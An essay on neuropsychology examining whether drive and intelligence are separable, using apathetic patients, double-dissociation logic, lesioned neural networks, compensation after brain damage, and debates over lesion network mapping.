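The correlation between drive and intelligence in healthy people matters a great deal, because plenty of clever people start very little. If the two were unrelated, about 1 in 13 healthy people would be at least two standard deviations better at reasoning than at starting things. The change in KD after his strokes is therefore better evidence of impairment than any gap between two scores taken afterwards.

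### The gap that prompting closes

The objections weaken the inference to separate systems, but they don't explain why prompting made much more difference to KD than it does to healthy people. Healthy people also take IQ tests with an examiner. With that help KD did about as well as they do, but without it he did far less than they do. Davies argues that dissociations support a theory by inference to the best explanation rather than by proof. For the purest cases, the best explanation still seems to be that the damage impaired reasoning much less than it impaired something that starts and sustains activity.

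The examiner supplies only the questions, so the patients must find the answers with abilities that survived the lesion. This is good evidence that intelligence can operate separately from drive in the limited sense that it can work when somebody else supplies the initiative.

Tests differ in how often they prompt the person. An IQ test provides a new question every minute or so, while letter fluency provides one instruction and leaves the person to search for words. *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory* reports that patients with frontal damage scored about half a standard deviation below healthy people on fluid intelligence but 1.3 below on fluency, and that the fluency deficit remained after allowing for fluid intelligence. Shallice and Burgess's patients, who worked from one set of instructions for up to half an hour, did even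 worse relative to their test scores. These were different patients doing different tasks, so task difficulty could explain part of the trend.

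## Double dissociation: what the stronger evidence adds

A second patient with the opposite problem would make it much less likely that KD did well on tests only because they are easier than running one's own life. In 1955 Teuber set out the requirements for what he called a double dissociation: one patient who does normally on task I and badly on task II, and another, with a lesion in a different place, who shows the reverse.

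Two memory patients, HM and KF, show what the second patient can add. In the 1960s most psychologists thought that information reached long-term memory through short-term memory. HM fitted that theory because he seemed to have kept the first stage and lost the second. After surgeons removed parts of both his temporal lobes, he could not commit new events to long-term memory, but he could still repeat six digits forwards and five backwards.

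A head injury had damaged KF's left parietal lobe, towards the back of the brain, and when he heard two digits he could recall only the first. Yet he learned new material normally on a standard test of long-term memory. If everything had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory, he should have learned very little. According to Davies, when Tim Shallice first heard about KF, he told the colleague who had found the patient that the pattern was "theoretically impossible".

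Like HM, the apathetic patients provide only one half of a double dissociation. Perhaps daily life requires everything an IQ test requires and something more, and they have lost only the extra part. KF's counterpart would be a patient who reasons badly even with an examiner's help but starts as many activities as before. If tests and daily life drew on one capacity, and tests needed less of it, no such patient could exist, because any damage that lowered the test score would lower unprompted activity at least as much.

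### Why the patients' scores have to cross

Researchers have used "double dissociation" for two different patterns, which Shallice distinguished. In the weaker one, each patient does significantly better on one task than on the other, and they differ in which task that is. These invented scores would qualify:

| | Task I | Task II |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 100 | 70 |
| Patient B | 10 | 40 |

A is better at task I and B is better at task II, so it is tempting to infer two systems. But a single capacity, c, could produce all four scores. Suppose A has 0.7 of it left and B has 0.4, and that between those levels

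task I = 300c − 110

task II = 100c

A then scores 100 on task I and 70 on task II, while B scores 10 and 40. Performance on task I holds up under modest damage and then drops sharply, while performance on task II declines steadily. B is worse than A at both tasks, and the only difference between them is that B has more damage.

Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, give a similar example with patients who have 75% and 30% of a shared capacity. They point out that performance on well-practised tasks commonly stays near the ceiling until much of the capacity is lost, as in task I here.

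Shallice's stronger pattern requires patient A to do significantly better than patient B on task I, and B to do significantly better than A on task II. For instance, B might score 10 on task I and 90 on task II. A single capacity cannot produce this pattern if having more of it never makes anyone worse at a task. A's better score on task I would mean that A has more of the capacity left, but B's better score on task II would mean that B has more, and both cannot be true.

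The argument also assumes that the same capacity would produce the same score in both people. This is only roughly true, because healthy people differ in schooling and temperament. Without evidence that each patient got worse after the lesion, a healthy pair in which one person was intelligent but had little drive and the other was less intelligent but had more drive would count as a double dissociation.

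### Two patients with pallidal damage

Riveros and colleagues cite two case reports that come closest to such a pair for drive. Both involve the pallidum, part of which KD's strokes had destroyed. In 1996 Mori and colleagues described a patient whose lower (ventral) pallidum had died on both sides, and who had a disorder of motivation but no impairment of executive function. In 1993 Haaxma and colleagues described a patient with damage to the upper (dorsal) pallidum on both sides, who had impaired executive function but no loss of self-activation.

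If these descriptions are right, the dorsal patient did more without prompting than the ventral patient but did worse on executive tests. The dorsal case is more informative for the objection about difficulty, because that patient did badly on tasks with an examiner but well at unprompted activity.

The measures of initiative and executive function are poorly matched, however. A doctor judges loss of self-activation from how a patient behaves, and a patient who starts a fifth fewer things than before might well seem unaffected. Executive tests can detect much smaller changes. Riveros and colleagues also give no scores for either patient, so it is unclear whether the two took comparable tests or how much their results differed. The crossover probably holds despite the coarse rating of initiative, because the ventral patient had an obvious loss and the dorsal patient did not. It is less secure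 for executive function, where the size of the difference matters.

A bigger problem is that executive function is not the same as intelligence. LD, the young man who lost his initiative after a heroin overdose, had an average score on Raven's matrices but did very badly on several executive tests. The dorsal patient could also have had a normal IQ. So the pair is decent evidence that lesions can damage initiative and executive control separately, but weaker evidence that the same is true of initiative and general reasoning.

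Riveros and colleagues count Mr. A, who lost his drug cravings after a methadone overdose, as another patient with ventral damage and intact executive function. But he was severely depressed and his damage was not specifically ventral, so he is a doubtful example. Without him, there is roughly one patient on each side of the dissociation.

Even a solid double dissociation would not show that the pallidum contains two distinct systems. Shallice gives the example of two people with blind spots, one who can see at 9 degrees from the centre of vision but not at 15, and another who can see at 15 but not at 9. They form a perfect double dissociation, but the visual cortex is a continuous map, with no separate system for each angle. Riveros and colleagues describe the connections from the frontal lobes to the striatum as a gradient running from the ventral part, which serves motivation, to the dorsal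 part, which serves planning and movement. The pallidal patients may have had lesions at opposite ends of a similar gradient.

### Animals without a cortex

Experiments on animals provide more dramatic examples of drive without much intelligence. *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (Merker, 2007) reviews studies in which experimenters removed the cortex of rats, often soon after birth. The rats still ate, groomed, played and defended themselves. Both sexes could mate with normal partners, although parts of their mating behaviour were missing or clumsy, and females could raise young.

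These rats pursued food and mates without a cortex, the part of the brain that people mostly rely on for reasoning. This does not establish that an animal can pursue them without intelligence, because Merker also reports that rats without a cortex did as well as intact rats on several learning tests. Learning where food is and going to get it takes some intelligence, in the sense of fitting means to ends, and structures below the cortex evidently supply it.

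A rat without a cortex also cannot serve as KD's counterpart, because the argument from a crossover requires two individuals whose brains were organised the same way before the damage and who then did the same tasks. A better comparison for that rat would be another rat, such as one of those that had lost nearly all the dopamine in their striatum and never ate or drank on their own. The rats without a cortex clearly do better than the dopamine-depleted rats at seeking food, so a crossover would require the dopamine-depleted rats to do better on a test of reasoning.

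That test would be hard to arrange. Experimenters usually assess a rat's reasoning by making it work for food, and a rat that does not pursue food would fail however well it could reason. An examiner can just ask a patient questions, which is one reason patients remain more useful than animals here, even though experimenters can choose where to place an animal's lesion.

### Networks that dissociate without separate modules

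Some researchers have produced double dissociations in artificial neural networks that have no separate parts for the two tasks. These networks consist of simple units joined by weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network gives the right outputs, and researchers can then "lesion" it by deleting units or connections. The results depend heavily on the size of the network and the kind of damage.

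#### Plaut's reading network

David Plaut's 1995 experiment concerned two real patients with reading problems. CAV could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, while PW could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. Their scores cross in the strong sense, so one might infer that the brain reads abstract and concrete words with separate systems.

Plaut trained a network to get from the spelling of 40 words to their meanings and pronunciations. One set of connections produced a first approximation to a word's meaning, and a feedback loop then refined it. Every word used both. When Plaut removed 20% of the connections leading in from the spelling, the network became much worse at abstract words than at concrete ones. When he removed 70% of the connections from the meaning units to the feedback loop, it did worse on concrete words. Concrete words had more features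 in their meanings, which helped the feedback loop repair a poor first approximation. Abstract words relied less on the loop, so damaging it affected them less.

Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, accepts the result but thinks the disagreement is largely about the word "module", because the two sets of connections do different jobs even if neither is reserved for one kind of word. This is a fair point, but it means that a double dissociation may reveal two processes that both tasks use in different proportions, instead of one process for each task. Drive and reasoning could easily be related like that. Solving a puzzle and organising a day might both need energising and planning, with more energising in one and more planning in the other.

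#### Small networks

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, used a much simpler task. Their network had to copy a string of eight ones and zeros, except that for certain strings it had to flip the last three digits. There were 224 strings that followed the rule and 32 exceptions. The middle layer had 16 units, about twice the minimum for the task. These were the strongest effects they found in a typical network:

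| Damage | Errors on rule strings | Errors on exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Removing one unit | 0.9% | 50% |
| Removing another unit | 50% | 25% |
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50% |
| Removing another connection | 41.5% | 0% |
| Weakening every connection equally | 0% | 96.9% |

The results for the two single connections form a complete crossover double dissociation, although the network has no module for rules or for exceptions. But a network this small depends heavily on individual units and connections, and no single cell matters that much in a human brain. Bullinaria reports that as he and Chater made their networks larger, the double dissociations disappeared and only the loss of exceptions remained. To avoid depending so heavily on individual units, the networks needed tens or even hundreds of times as many middle-layer units as the task strictly required. Damage spread evenly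 across the whole network never produced a double dissociation, even in the small networks.

Rules survive damage because of how the network learns. Examples that follow a rule push the weights in the same direction, so the network learns them early and gets them right by a wide margin. Exceptions push the weights in a different direction, so the margin is narrower. Common items withstand damage better than rare ones for the same reason.

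Bullinaria did produce a crossover in a large network with no modules, by setting these two influences against each other. He showed the network each irregular item about 30 times as often as each regular one. The network then lost mostly regular items when he removed a few middle-layer units, and mostly irregular items when he removed many. Removing connections produced the same reversal, but at a different rate. He could therefore get a crossover between two damaged networks by choosing the kind and amount of damage.

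The conditions are narrow but plausible for language. Irregular words tend to drop out of a language or become regular unless people use them often, so the ones that survive are common. It is much harder to think of a similar balance between solving puzzles and starting everyday activities.

#### Random damage and rare patients

Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, produced double dissociations through random damage. They trained a network with 200 middle-layer units to form English plurals and past tenses, then made 1,065 damaged copies, each missing a random 3% of its connections. Across the copies, performance on regular verbs and performance on irregular nouns each formed a lopsided bell curve. The two scores were only partly correlated, so some copies kept their regular verbs and lost many irregular nouns, and others did the reverse.

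Some of this variation probably comes from small numbers. The training set had only 26 irregular nouns, and the undamaged network got 20 of them right, so losing one more noun lowered its score by five percentage points. Apathy questionnaires like KD's are also short, so a couple of answers can move a person across the cutoff.

Plunkett and Bandelow later repeated the experiment on a larger scale, with 13,720 random lesions that each removed 1% of the connections. Davies reports the results for a strict definition, on which an ability was spared if it stayed at 95% or more of its original level and impaired if it fell to 50% or less. In 126 networks, regular verbs were spared and irregular verbs impaired. Only one network showed the reverse. The chance that two randomly chosen networks would form a double dissociation is therefore

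2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720) ≈ 1.3 in a million.

Accidental double dissociations are more likely to be reported than that rarity suggests, because neurologists do not choose patients at random. As Juola and Plunkett point out, a doctor on an emergency ward sees many patients with head injuries and writes up the few with interesting symptoms. If one lesion in 13,720 produces the rarer pattern, doctors who between them see 10,000 patients have about an even chance of seeing it. The estimate is very rough, since it rests on a single network, but it shows why the number of published cases matters less than the number of patients they came from. Nobody seems to know how many patients the pallidal cases came from.

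#### A network with too much or too little feedback

Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, got around the argument from crossing scores altogether. Their network draws curves by repeatedly calculating

x(n+1) = λ × x(n) × (1 − x(n−1))

and plotting each value against the one before. The number λ sets the strength of feedback. Below 2 the network draws a spiral, and above 2 it draws a loop. Suppose it normally uses 1.95 for spirals and 2.05 for loops. Damage that weakens feedback by 5% turns the 2.05 into about 1.95, so the network can still draw spirals but not loops. Damage that strengthens feedback by 5%, by removing mostly inhibitory connections, turns the 1.95 into about 2.05, and the network can draw loops but not spirals.

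Each unit contributes to both tasks and none matters much alone, so the double dissociation is not due to the network's small size. It occurs because more feedback helps with loops but harms spirals, whereas Shallice's argument requires that more of a capacity never does harm. Dopamine might conceivably be a similar setting in the brain, since too little is associated with apathy and extra stimulation of its receptors gives some patients compulsions. But to explain the pallidal pair this way, the change that preserved the dorsal patient's initiative would also have to have damaged that patient's executive function. Ganis and Chater's example shows that this is possible but gives no reason to expect it.

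In 1988 John Dunn and Kim Kirsner had proposed a stricter standard, called reversed association, that deals with a single setting of this kind. It requires performance on the two tasks to rise and fall together in some comparisons and to move in opposite directions in others. For drive and executive function, comparing the ventral and dorsal patients would show the opposite movement. Comparing a healthy person with a patient who had both problems, such as LD in the early years, would show the two changing together.

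No single setting could then account for all four people. If turning it down removed drive, turning it up removed executive function, and a healthy person had both at a middle position, then no position could remove both. Plaut's kind of explanation would still work, because it involves two processes that a lesion can damage independently.

### Weighing the explanations

Bullinaria credits Dunn and Kirsner with showing that we cannot always infer separate modules from a double dissociation. Davies agrees but thinks this matters little, because a double dissociation, like any other evidence, can support separate systems without proving them. He finds it odd that people publish papers with titles like *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* or Dunn and Kirsner's *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003), when nobody has written one called "Reaction times don't mean much".

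He puts this in terms of probability. Let T₂ be the theory that two systems are involved, T₁ the theory that there is only one, and DD the double dissociation. Then

P(T₂ given DD) / P(T₁ given DD) = [P(DD given T₂) / P(DD given T₁)] × [P(T₂) / P(T₁)]

The last ratio is how plausible one theory was relative to the other beforehand. Suppose a double dissociation is ten times as likely if there are two systems as if there is one. Someone who started out thinking the theories equally plausible should now favour two systems by ten to one, while someone who had favoured a single system by fifty to one should still favour it, but only by five to one.

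Even before considering a double dissociation, drive and intelligence seem fairly likely to be at least partly separate. Turning expected rewards into effort looks very different from completing a pattern of shapes, whereas abstract and concrete words are similar enough that it would not be surprising if the brain read both in the same way. Schmidt's grip experiment had also given some reason to think that turning expected rewards into effort involves a process of its own. So a demonstration that one network can lose either regular or irregular verbs is only a modest reason to doubt that drive and reasoning rely on different processes.

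The positions of the lesions could change the odds further. Teuber's definition required different positions, but many later researchers dropped that condition. Davies argues that different positions strengthen the evidence, and Plunkett and Bandelow agree, because random damage to a uniform network should produce both kinds of patient wherever the lesions fall. The positions in the pallidal cases match the theory, but with only one patient of each kind, they would match it half the time by chance. Ten patients who all fitted the theory would be stronger evidence, because chance would produce that result far less often. Even that would not count against Plaut's explanation, which also predicts that different lesion sites will have different effects.

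### What even a perfect pair would leave open

Suppose neurologists found an ideal pair of patients. One has a normal IQ but hardly any initiative, and the other has a very low IQ after a lesion but as much initiative as before. The pair would show that drive and intelligence each depend on something that the other does not need to the same degree, but not how much the two have in common.

In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater uses allergies to make the point. One person can eat peanuts but not prawns, and another can eat prawns but not peanuts. People digest both foods with the same system, and the difference lies in some small chemical detail, but someone who knew nothing about anatomy might conclude that there is a separate digestive system for each. Similarly, drive and intelligence might share most of their machinery and differ in a few vulnerable parts.

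They might even depend on each other. Suppose that a person needs both reasoning ability, r, and drive, d, to do well on a test, but that the test requires only half as much drive as daily life because the examiner helps:

test score = 100 × the smaller of r and 2d

unprompted activity = 100 × d

| | r | d | Test score | Unprompted activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient with reduced drive | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
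| Patient with reduced reasoning | 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 100 |
| Person with no drive at all | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One patient reasons better but has less drive than the other, so the pair meets Shallice's stronger standard. Yet in this model nobody can solve a puzzle without some drive. A double dissociation can therefore be excellent evidence that drive and reasoning can be damaged separately, while leaving open whether reasoning can work without drive. The patient with poor reasoning and plenty of initiative does not help answer that question, because he shows only that drive can work without much reasoning.

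Only someone like the person in the last row could settle the question. People with akinetic mutism may come close, but they hardly speak, so an examiner cannot tell whether they have stopped reasoning or are still reasoning but not reporting it.

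## Compensation, reorganisation and remote effects of damage

Researchers who use a patient to learn how healthy minds work usually assume that damage removes parts of a mind without adding any or reorganising the rest. This is called the subtractivity assumption. If it holds, KD's normal IQ suggests that healthy people also solve puzzles without using the part of the pallidum that he lost.

The assumption holds if patients manage with the abilities they have left, as a driver whose satnav breaks can get home with a road map that was already in the car. The assumption fails if the brain develops a new organisation, because the patient may then do a task in a way that no healthy person does.

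*Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes what looks like reorganisation in songbirds. Researchers permanently silenced many inhibitory cells in an area that controls song. The birds sang badly for 30 to 90 days, but eventually produced a song very like the original. Some activity in the area was still abnormal, so a circuit that worked differently was producing nearly the same song.

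Damage can also cause new symptoms later. LD, the young man who lost his initiative after a heroin overdose, developed dystonia about a year afterwards, with involuntary muscle contractions that held his left hand in a fist. His brain had evidently gone on changing. Riveros and colleagues note that such a delay is not unusual after the basal ganglia have lost oxygen.

### Compensation by intact regions

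Eye movements provide a clear example of existing brain areas compensating for damage to another. The frontal eye field, in the frontal lobe, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, both connect directly to the brainstem cells that move the eyes. According to *Methods matter*, animals that permanently lose just one of these areas have only temporary trouble making rapid eye movements, while animals that lose both have lasting trouble.

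An experimenter who destroyed only the frontal eye field in animals, and tested them after they had recovered, might wrongly conclude that this area plays no part in eye movements. The same mistake is possible with intelligence. Suppose healthy people use the limbic loop to keep working on a puzzle, but can use another circuit if that loop fails. A patient tested a year after a stroke could then have a normal IQ even though the stroke destroyed something that reasoning normally uses. Some AI language models compensate in a similar way when researchers switch off one of their components, an effect called self-repair.

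Compensation can begin immediately. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* describes an experiment by Trouche and colleagues on animals that had learned to prefer a place where they received cocaine. In part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, the researchers tagged the cells that had been active in that place. When they silenced those cells, other cells that had been quiet became active and formed an alternative map of the place. The animals then lost their preference for it as a neutral memory replaced the old one. A researcher who assumed subtractivity might mistake this for the simple deletion of a want.

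### Remote effects and sudden inactivation

Diaschisis is a loss of function in an intact region that no longer receives its usual input from a damaged one. It can lead researchers to attribute a deficit to the wrong part of the brain. For instance, a scan four months after LD's overdose showed reduced blood flow in the prefrontal cortex on both sides, although the worst damage was in the basal ganglia. His lack of initiative might have come from that damage or from reduced input to the frontal areas.

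Thovinakere, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Ventromedial frontoinsular connectivity is associated with long-term smoking behavior change in aging*, suggest that diaschisis probably contributed to the loss of the urge to smoke after insula damage, because other parts of the network had lost their input from the insula. If so, the insula may not itself produce the urge.

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) provides the best experimental evidence on this problem. The study compared the effects of suddenly and briefly inactivating a brain region with those of destroying it, in rats and songbirds. Sudden inactivation badly disrupted learned skills (a practised movement in rats and song in birds), but animals with permanent lesions of the same regions recovered those skills.

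In the birds, the researchers traced the disruption to a second area, downstream of the one they had silenced, which stopped working properly when the first suddenly went quiet. After a permanent lesion to the first area, the second adjusted its activity within days, and the song returned. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi told The Scientist, in *Complications of Brain Manipulations*, that the study explicitly showed that a sudden manipulation can have effects at a distance.

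Sudden inactivation can therefore make a region look essential to a skill when it only helps to keep another region working. Researchers call this role permissive, whereas a region with an instructive role supplies information that the skill needs. Permanent lesions are hard to interpret for a different reason. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits with reversible neural activity* points out that when an animal recovers from one, either the region was never directly involved in the skill or another region has taken over.

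A study of mice suggests that recovery can hide a brain region's contribution to learning, as it can for movement. In *Ketamine disinhibits dendrites and enhances calcium signals in prefrontal dendritic spines*, researchers permanently reduced the activity of a group of inhibitory cells in the prefrontal cortex. More than four weeks later, the mice still learned normally to fear a signal that preceded a shock. When the researchers instead used a drug to reduce the activity of such cells suddenly, the mice learned less well. The researchers suspect that other regions had compensated in the first group. However, the two manipulations also differed in other ways, so timing may not fully explain the difference in learning.

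If drive has a permissive role in reasoning, a stroke that destroyed part of the drive system would disrupt reasoning at first. The frontal cortex would then adjust, and reasoning would return while initiative stayed low. The travelling salesman with thalamic strokes followed roughly this course. His recovery would look much the same if the strokes had caused only temporary swelling near circuits that serve reasoning.

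Testing patients in the first days might distinguish these possibilities, but a patient who starts nothing is hard to test. Even at four months, LD completed only part of the test battery because of his lack of initiative. A low score at that stage could mean that he couldn't reason or that he didn't keep going.

### How LD's symptoms changed

Timing matters even without compensation, because two abilities can recover at different speeds. LD took tests of thinking 4, 15 and 36 months after his heart stopped, and doctors rated his drive at 15 and 36 months. Between the two ratings, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%. He now chose films to watch and went shopping regularly. He also reported more feelings and thoughts, and said he was dreaming again.

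His test results changed less:

| Test | Healthy average (standard deviation) | 4 months | 15 months | 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | 100 (15) | Not tested | 99 | 92 |
| Verbal IQ | 100 (15) | Not tested | 79 | 84 |
| Mattis scale, a general screen for dementia | 140 (4) | 111 | 124 | 127 |
| Words recalled without hints | 39 (5) | Not tested | 15 | 13 |
| Correct names for card-sorting rules | 14 (2) | Not tested | 2 | 3 |
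| Correct card sorts | 15 (2) | Not tested | 8 | 12 |
| Words beginning with a given letter | 16 (5) | Not tested | 3 | 9 |
| Words from a given category | 23 (5) | Not tested | 8 | 15 |
| Naming ink colours that conflict with the printed word | 45 (10) | Not tested | 16 | 29 |

Fifteen months after his injury, LD had lost both initiative and executive function. By 36 months he had regained a fair amount of initiative, but his executive function was still poor, which is closer to the reverse of KD's pattern. The same injury therefore produced an association between the two deficits at first and a partial dissociation later.

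Riveros and colleagues attribute the change to the location of the damage. A detailed scan at three years showed that the damage was worst towards the front of the upper (dorsal) striatum, and that most of the lower (ventral) striatum had survived. The pallidum showed the same gradient. They propose that the ventral tissue, which serves motivation, was injured but not destroyed, so it could recover and restore LD's drive, while the dorsal tissue was permanently lost.

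This explanation fits the two pallidal patients described by Mori's and Haaxma's groups, but it was made after the fact. Riveros and colleagues did not follow LD's brain activity over time, so they could not show that the ventral circuits became active again as his drive returned. They also did not repeat the early blood-flow scan, so his frontal cortex may instead have recovered from diaschisis. LD also had mild damage to the frontal white matter and moderate shrinkage of both hippocampi, which might account for his poor memory.

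The dissociation is also less clear than Riveros and colleagues' description of "stability" suggests. On the last four tests in the table, LD closed roughly half of the gap between him and healthy people. The two word tests and the card sorts require people to produce their own answers, so the return of initiative could have helped him with them. He also still depended on other people to get through complex activities, so his initiative had not fully returned. The ratings are not perfectly reliable either, since LD said that he no longer had compulsions but his score on the scale that measures them hadn't changed.

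LD's scores on Raven's matrices give more support to separability. If lack of drive had been impairing his reasoning, his score should have risen when his drive improved. It was normal at 15 months and seven points lower at 36 months, a difference small enough to be chance. So with an examiner present, a large change in LD's drive made no visible difference to this kind of reasoning.

### Lesion network mapping

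Since symptoms can arise far from a lesion, some researchers look for the network that a lesion disturbs instead of the spot it destroys. They began using a method called lesion network mapping for this in 2015. Joutsa and colleagues used it to link lesions that ended smokers' addictions. It has three steps:

1. Researchers trace each patient's lesion onto a standard map of the brain.
2. They turn to scans of about 1,000 healthy people at rest. In each scan, they measure how closely activity at the lesion's location rises and falls with activity everywhere else, and then combine the results into one map for that lesion.
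3. They combine the maps of all patients with the same symptom, and keep the regions that are connected to most of the lesions, such as 75% of them.

In some studies, researchers instead finish by looking for connections that go with worse symptoms or that distinguish patients who have the symptom from those who don't. Neither version requires measuring activity in the patients' own brains. This makes the method cheap, but it cannot detect compensation because the healthy volunteers have no brain damage to compensate for.

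In January 2026, van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argued that the method gives much the same answer whatever the symptom. Their argument starts from simple arithmetic. Leaving out optional thresholds, the value of the final map at region r is

map(r) = average over patients of C(lesion, r)

where C(lesion, r) is the connection between the lesion's location and r in healthy people. Every study uses the same table of healthy connections, or a very similar one, and only selects different rows from it.

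In a hypothetical brain with five regions, one is a hub whose activity has a correlation of 0.6 with each of the other four, regions 1 to 4. Those four have correlations of only 0.1 with one another. Two patients who have lost their initiative have lesions in regions 1 and 2, and two patients who have lost their memory have lesions in regions 3 and 4. For each symptom, the hub's average correlation with the damaged regions is 0.6, higher than any other region's. The hub would therefore appear to be involved in both symptoms, although it may have nothing to do with either.

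Real brains have hubs too, and scattered lesions will tend to point to them. Van den Heuvel and colleagues reanalysed 102 published networks and found the insula, the anterior cingulate and parts of the frontal cortex in up to 74% of them. When they moved the lesions used to map "disrupted agency", a disturbed sense of controlling one's own actions, to random places, the new map typically still had a correlation of 0.75 or more with the original. Across the maps for which they had the lesions, nine basic features of the healthy connection table accounted for 93% of the variation on average.

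Defenders of the method say they already deal with this. In Askham (2026), *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method*, the psychiatrist Shan Siddiqi points to specificity tests, which compare the lesions behind one symptom with lesions behind others. Siddiqi and Michael Fox, one of the method's developers, reanalysed their data and concluded that the results were specific to each condition. Van den Heuvel replies that no extra test can fix a method that draws every network from one set of healthy connections. Another neuroscientist, František Váša, takes a position between the two and notes that in a 2020 study the method failed to predict patients' deficits after a stroke.

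A fairer test compares real lesions with randomly placed ones. In *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) moved each lesion around the brain 10,000 times, preserving its size and shape and how much the lesions overlapped. They kept a region only if the real lesions were connected to it more consistently than the random ones. Some regions met this criterion for visual problems, memory loss and stuttering, but none did for migraine or for a mixture of lesions from different disorders. The memory result is more informative than the visual one, because lesions that impair vision mostly lie in the visual system anyway.

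Van den Heuvel and colleagues had tried a similar comparison on 78 maps, and 70 of them did no better than random lesions. The two groups set up their comparisons differently, so it isn't clear how many published maps would pass Cui's version. For now, it seems reasonable to trust a map that has done better than random lesions and to be wary of one that hasn't been tested against them.

That affects some of the evidence on changed wants. The correlation of 0.65 between Joutsa and colleagues' smoking and alcoholism maps is weaker support for a common addiction circuit than it seemed, because van den Heuvel and colleagues found that a typical published network correlated above 0.6 with 24 others, many of them for unrelated conditions. Still, Joutsa's comparison maps for 37 other variables didn't match the smoking map, which would be surprising if the method always gave the same result. The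 finding that some smokers lost the urge after brain damage doesn't depend on the maps.

A recent study of apathy, *Network localization of functional and structural correlates of apathy in Parkinson’s disease* (Yang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), is more vulnerable to the criticism. It used a related method to combine 195 brain locations from 24 studies, and found a network that included the insula, thalamus, caudate and parts of the frontal cortex. The results were similar when the researchers made the spheres around each location larger or smaller, but only a test with random locations could reveal a bias towards hubs. The caudate is a more promising part of the result than the insula, because it fits the lesion cases and is not among the regions that van den Heuvel's group found so often.

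Even a map that performs better than random lesions would not identify the cause of a symptom. Tsukazaki, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals* that the maps rest on correlations, so they can't show which part of a network produces the symptom or whether doctors should stimulate or inhibit it. They propose testing candidate circuits in animals before trying them in patients. Fox argued in The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool* that the most important test is whether a map helps patients. A successful treatment would justify using the target, but stimulating a hub might help with many conditions even if the hub causes none of them.

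### Which way the problems push

Compensation makes drive and intelligence look more separate than they are in a healthy brain, because it hides whatever the damaged region used to contribute to reasoning. Many of the best-known patients took their tests months or years after their injuries, when their brains had had time to compensate. Compensation matters less if the question is whether drive and intelligence can be separated at all. If a brain can adapt so that it reasons without a damaged drive system, then reasoning can work without that system, even if healthy people never reason that way.

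Diaschisis mostly has the opposite effect, making drive and intelligence look less separable than they are. A lesion confined to the drive system can weaken intact frontal areas that reasoning needs, so that two separate systems fail together and look like one. Sudden inactivation in animals has the same bias. Diaschisis can also lead researchers to attribute a deficit to the wrong region. That error would not affect the contrast between KD's IQ and how he spent his days at home, but it would weaken the argument from the two pallidal patients, which depends partly on where their lesions were.

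Tests soon after the damage tend to find many abilities impaired at once, which counts against separability, while later tests can find that one ability has recovered and another has not. Since doctors tend to write up the striking contrasts, the published cases probably favour separability.

If critics of lesion network mapping are right, the method is biased against showing that drive and intelligence are separable, because it would tend to produce similar maps for apathy and poor reasoning even if the two depended on different circuits.

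Compensation is the most serious of these biases for the apathetic patients, but it doesn't by itself explain why the salesman regained his reasoning and not his initiative. Perhaps the brain has more alternative pathways for reasoning than for initiative. In that case the two still depend to different degrees on the tissue he lost, which is enough for damage to impair one without the other.

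## Using intelligence versus acquiring it: what adult lesions leave out

Most of the patients who kept their intellect were adults when their brains were damaged. This is the basis of an objection to their cases:

1. These patients built up their knowledge and habits of reasoning while they had normal drive.
2. A brain may need something to build an ability that it doesn't need to go on using it.
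3. So a normal score after the damage shows, at most, that intelligence can run without drive (separate operation).
4. It leaves open whether anyone could become intelligent without drive (separate acquisition).

An experiment on rats supports the second step. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, researchers trained rats to press a lever with precise timing. Rats couldn't learn the skill without the cells that connect the motor cortex to the striatum, but silencing those cells after the rats had learned it didn't affect their performance. The researchers suggest that the motor cortex may be "tutoring" lower circuits, which can then produce the skill without it. Testing only trained rats would have missed the connection's role in learning.

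One reply to the objection is that a lot of learning needs no reward or effort. People learn the layout of their neighbourhood without trying, and children pick up the grammar of their first language long before anyone teaches it. If most learning is like that, the patients' drive may have contributed little to their learning, even though it was present at the time.

### Rats that learned a maze without food

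The classic evidence for this reply comes from Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik, who in 1930 put three groups of rats through a maze once a day. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* notes that all the rats were hungry. One group found food at the end every day, another never did, and the third found none until day 11.

By day 12 the third group was doing as well as the rats that had found food every day, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. A single meal could hardly have taught them the whole route, so they must have learned most of it earlier, when they had no reason to use it. Psychologists call this latent learning. Ormrod (2008) adds that the late-fed rats later did better than the rats that had always had food.

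The experiment is good evidence that rats can learn a maze without a food reward, but much weaker evidence that they can learn one without drive, because these rats were hungry and walked through the maze on their own. A rat with auto-activation deficit might have sat at the entrance, like the young woman on her bench in Corsica, and learned only what it could see from there. The unfed rats may also have had an unintended reward. Ormrod points out that they improved somewhat even before they found food, perhaps because reaching the end got them out of the maze.

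### Mice that cannot make dopamine

In *Dopamine-deficient mice are severely hypoactive, adipsic, and aphagic* (1995), Zhou and Palmiter described animals much closer to a learner without drive. They disabled a gene that cells need to make dopamine, then restored it in the cells that make noradrenaline, so that the mice lacked only dopamine. A few weeks after birth, the mice became very inactive and stopped feeding. Within minutes of a levodopa injection, they moved and ate more than normal mice.

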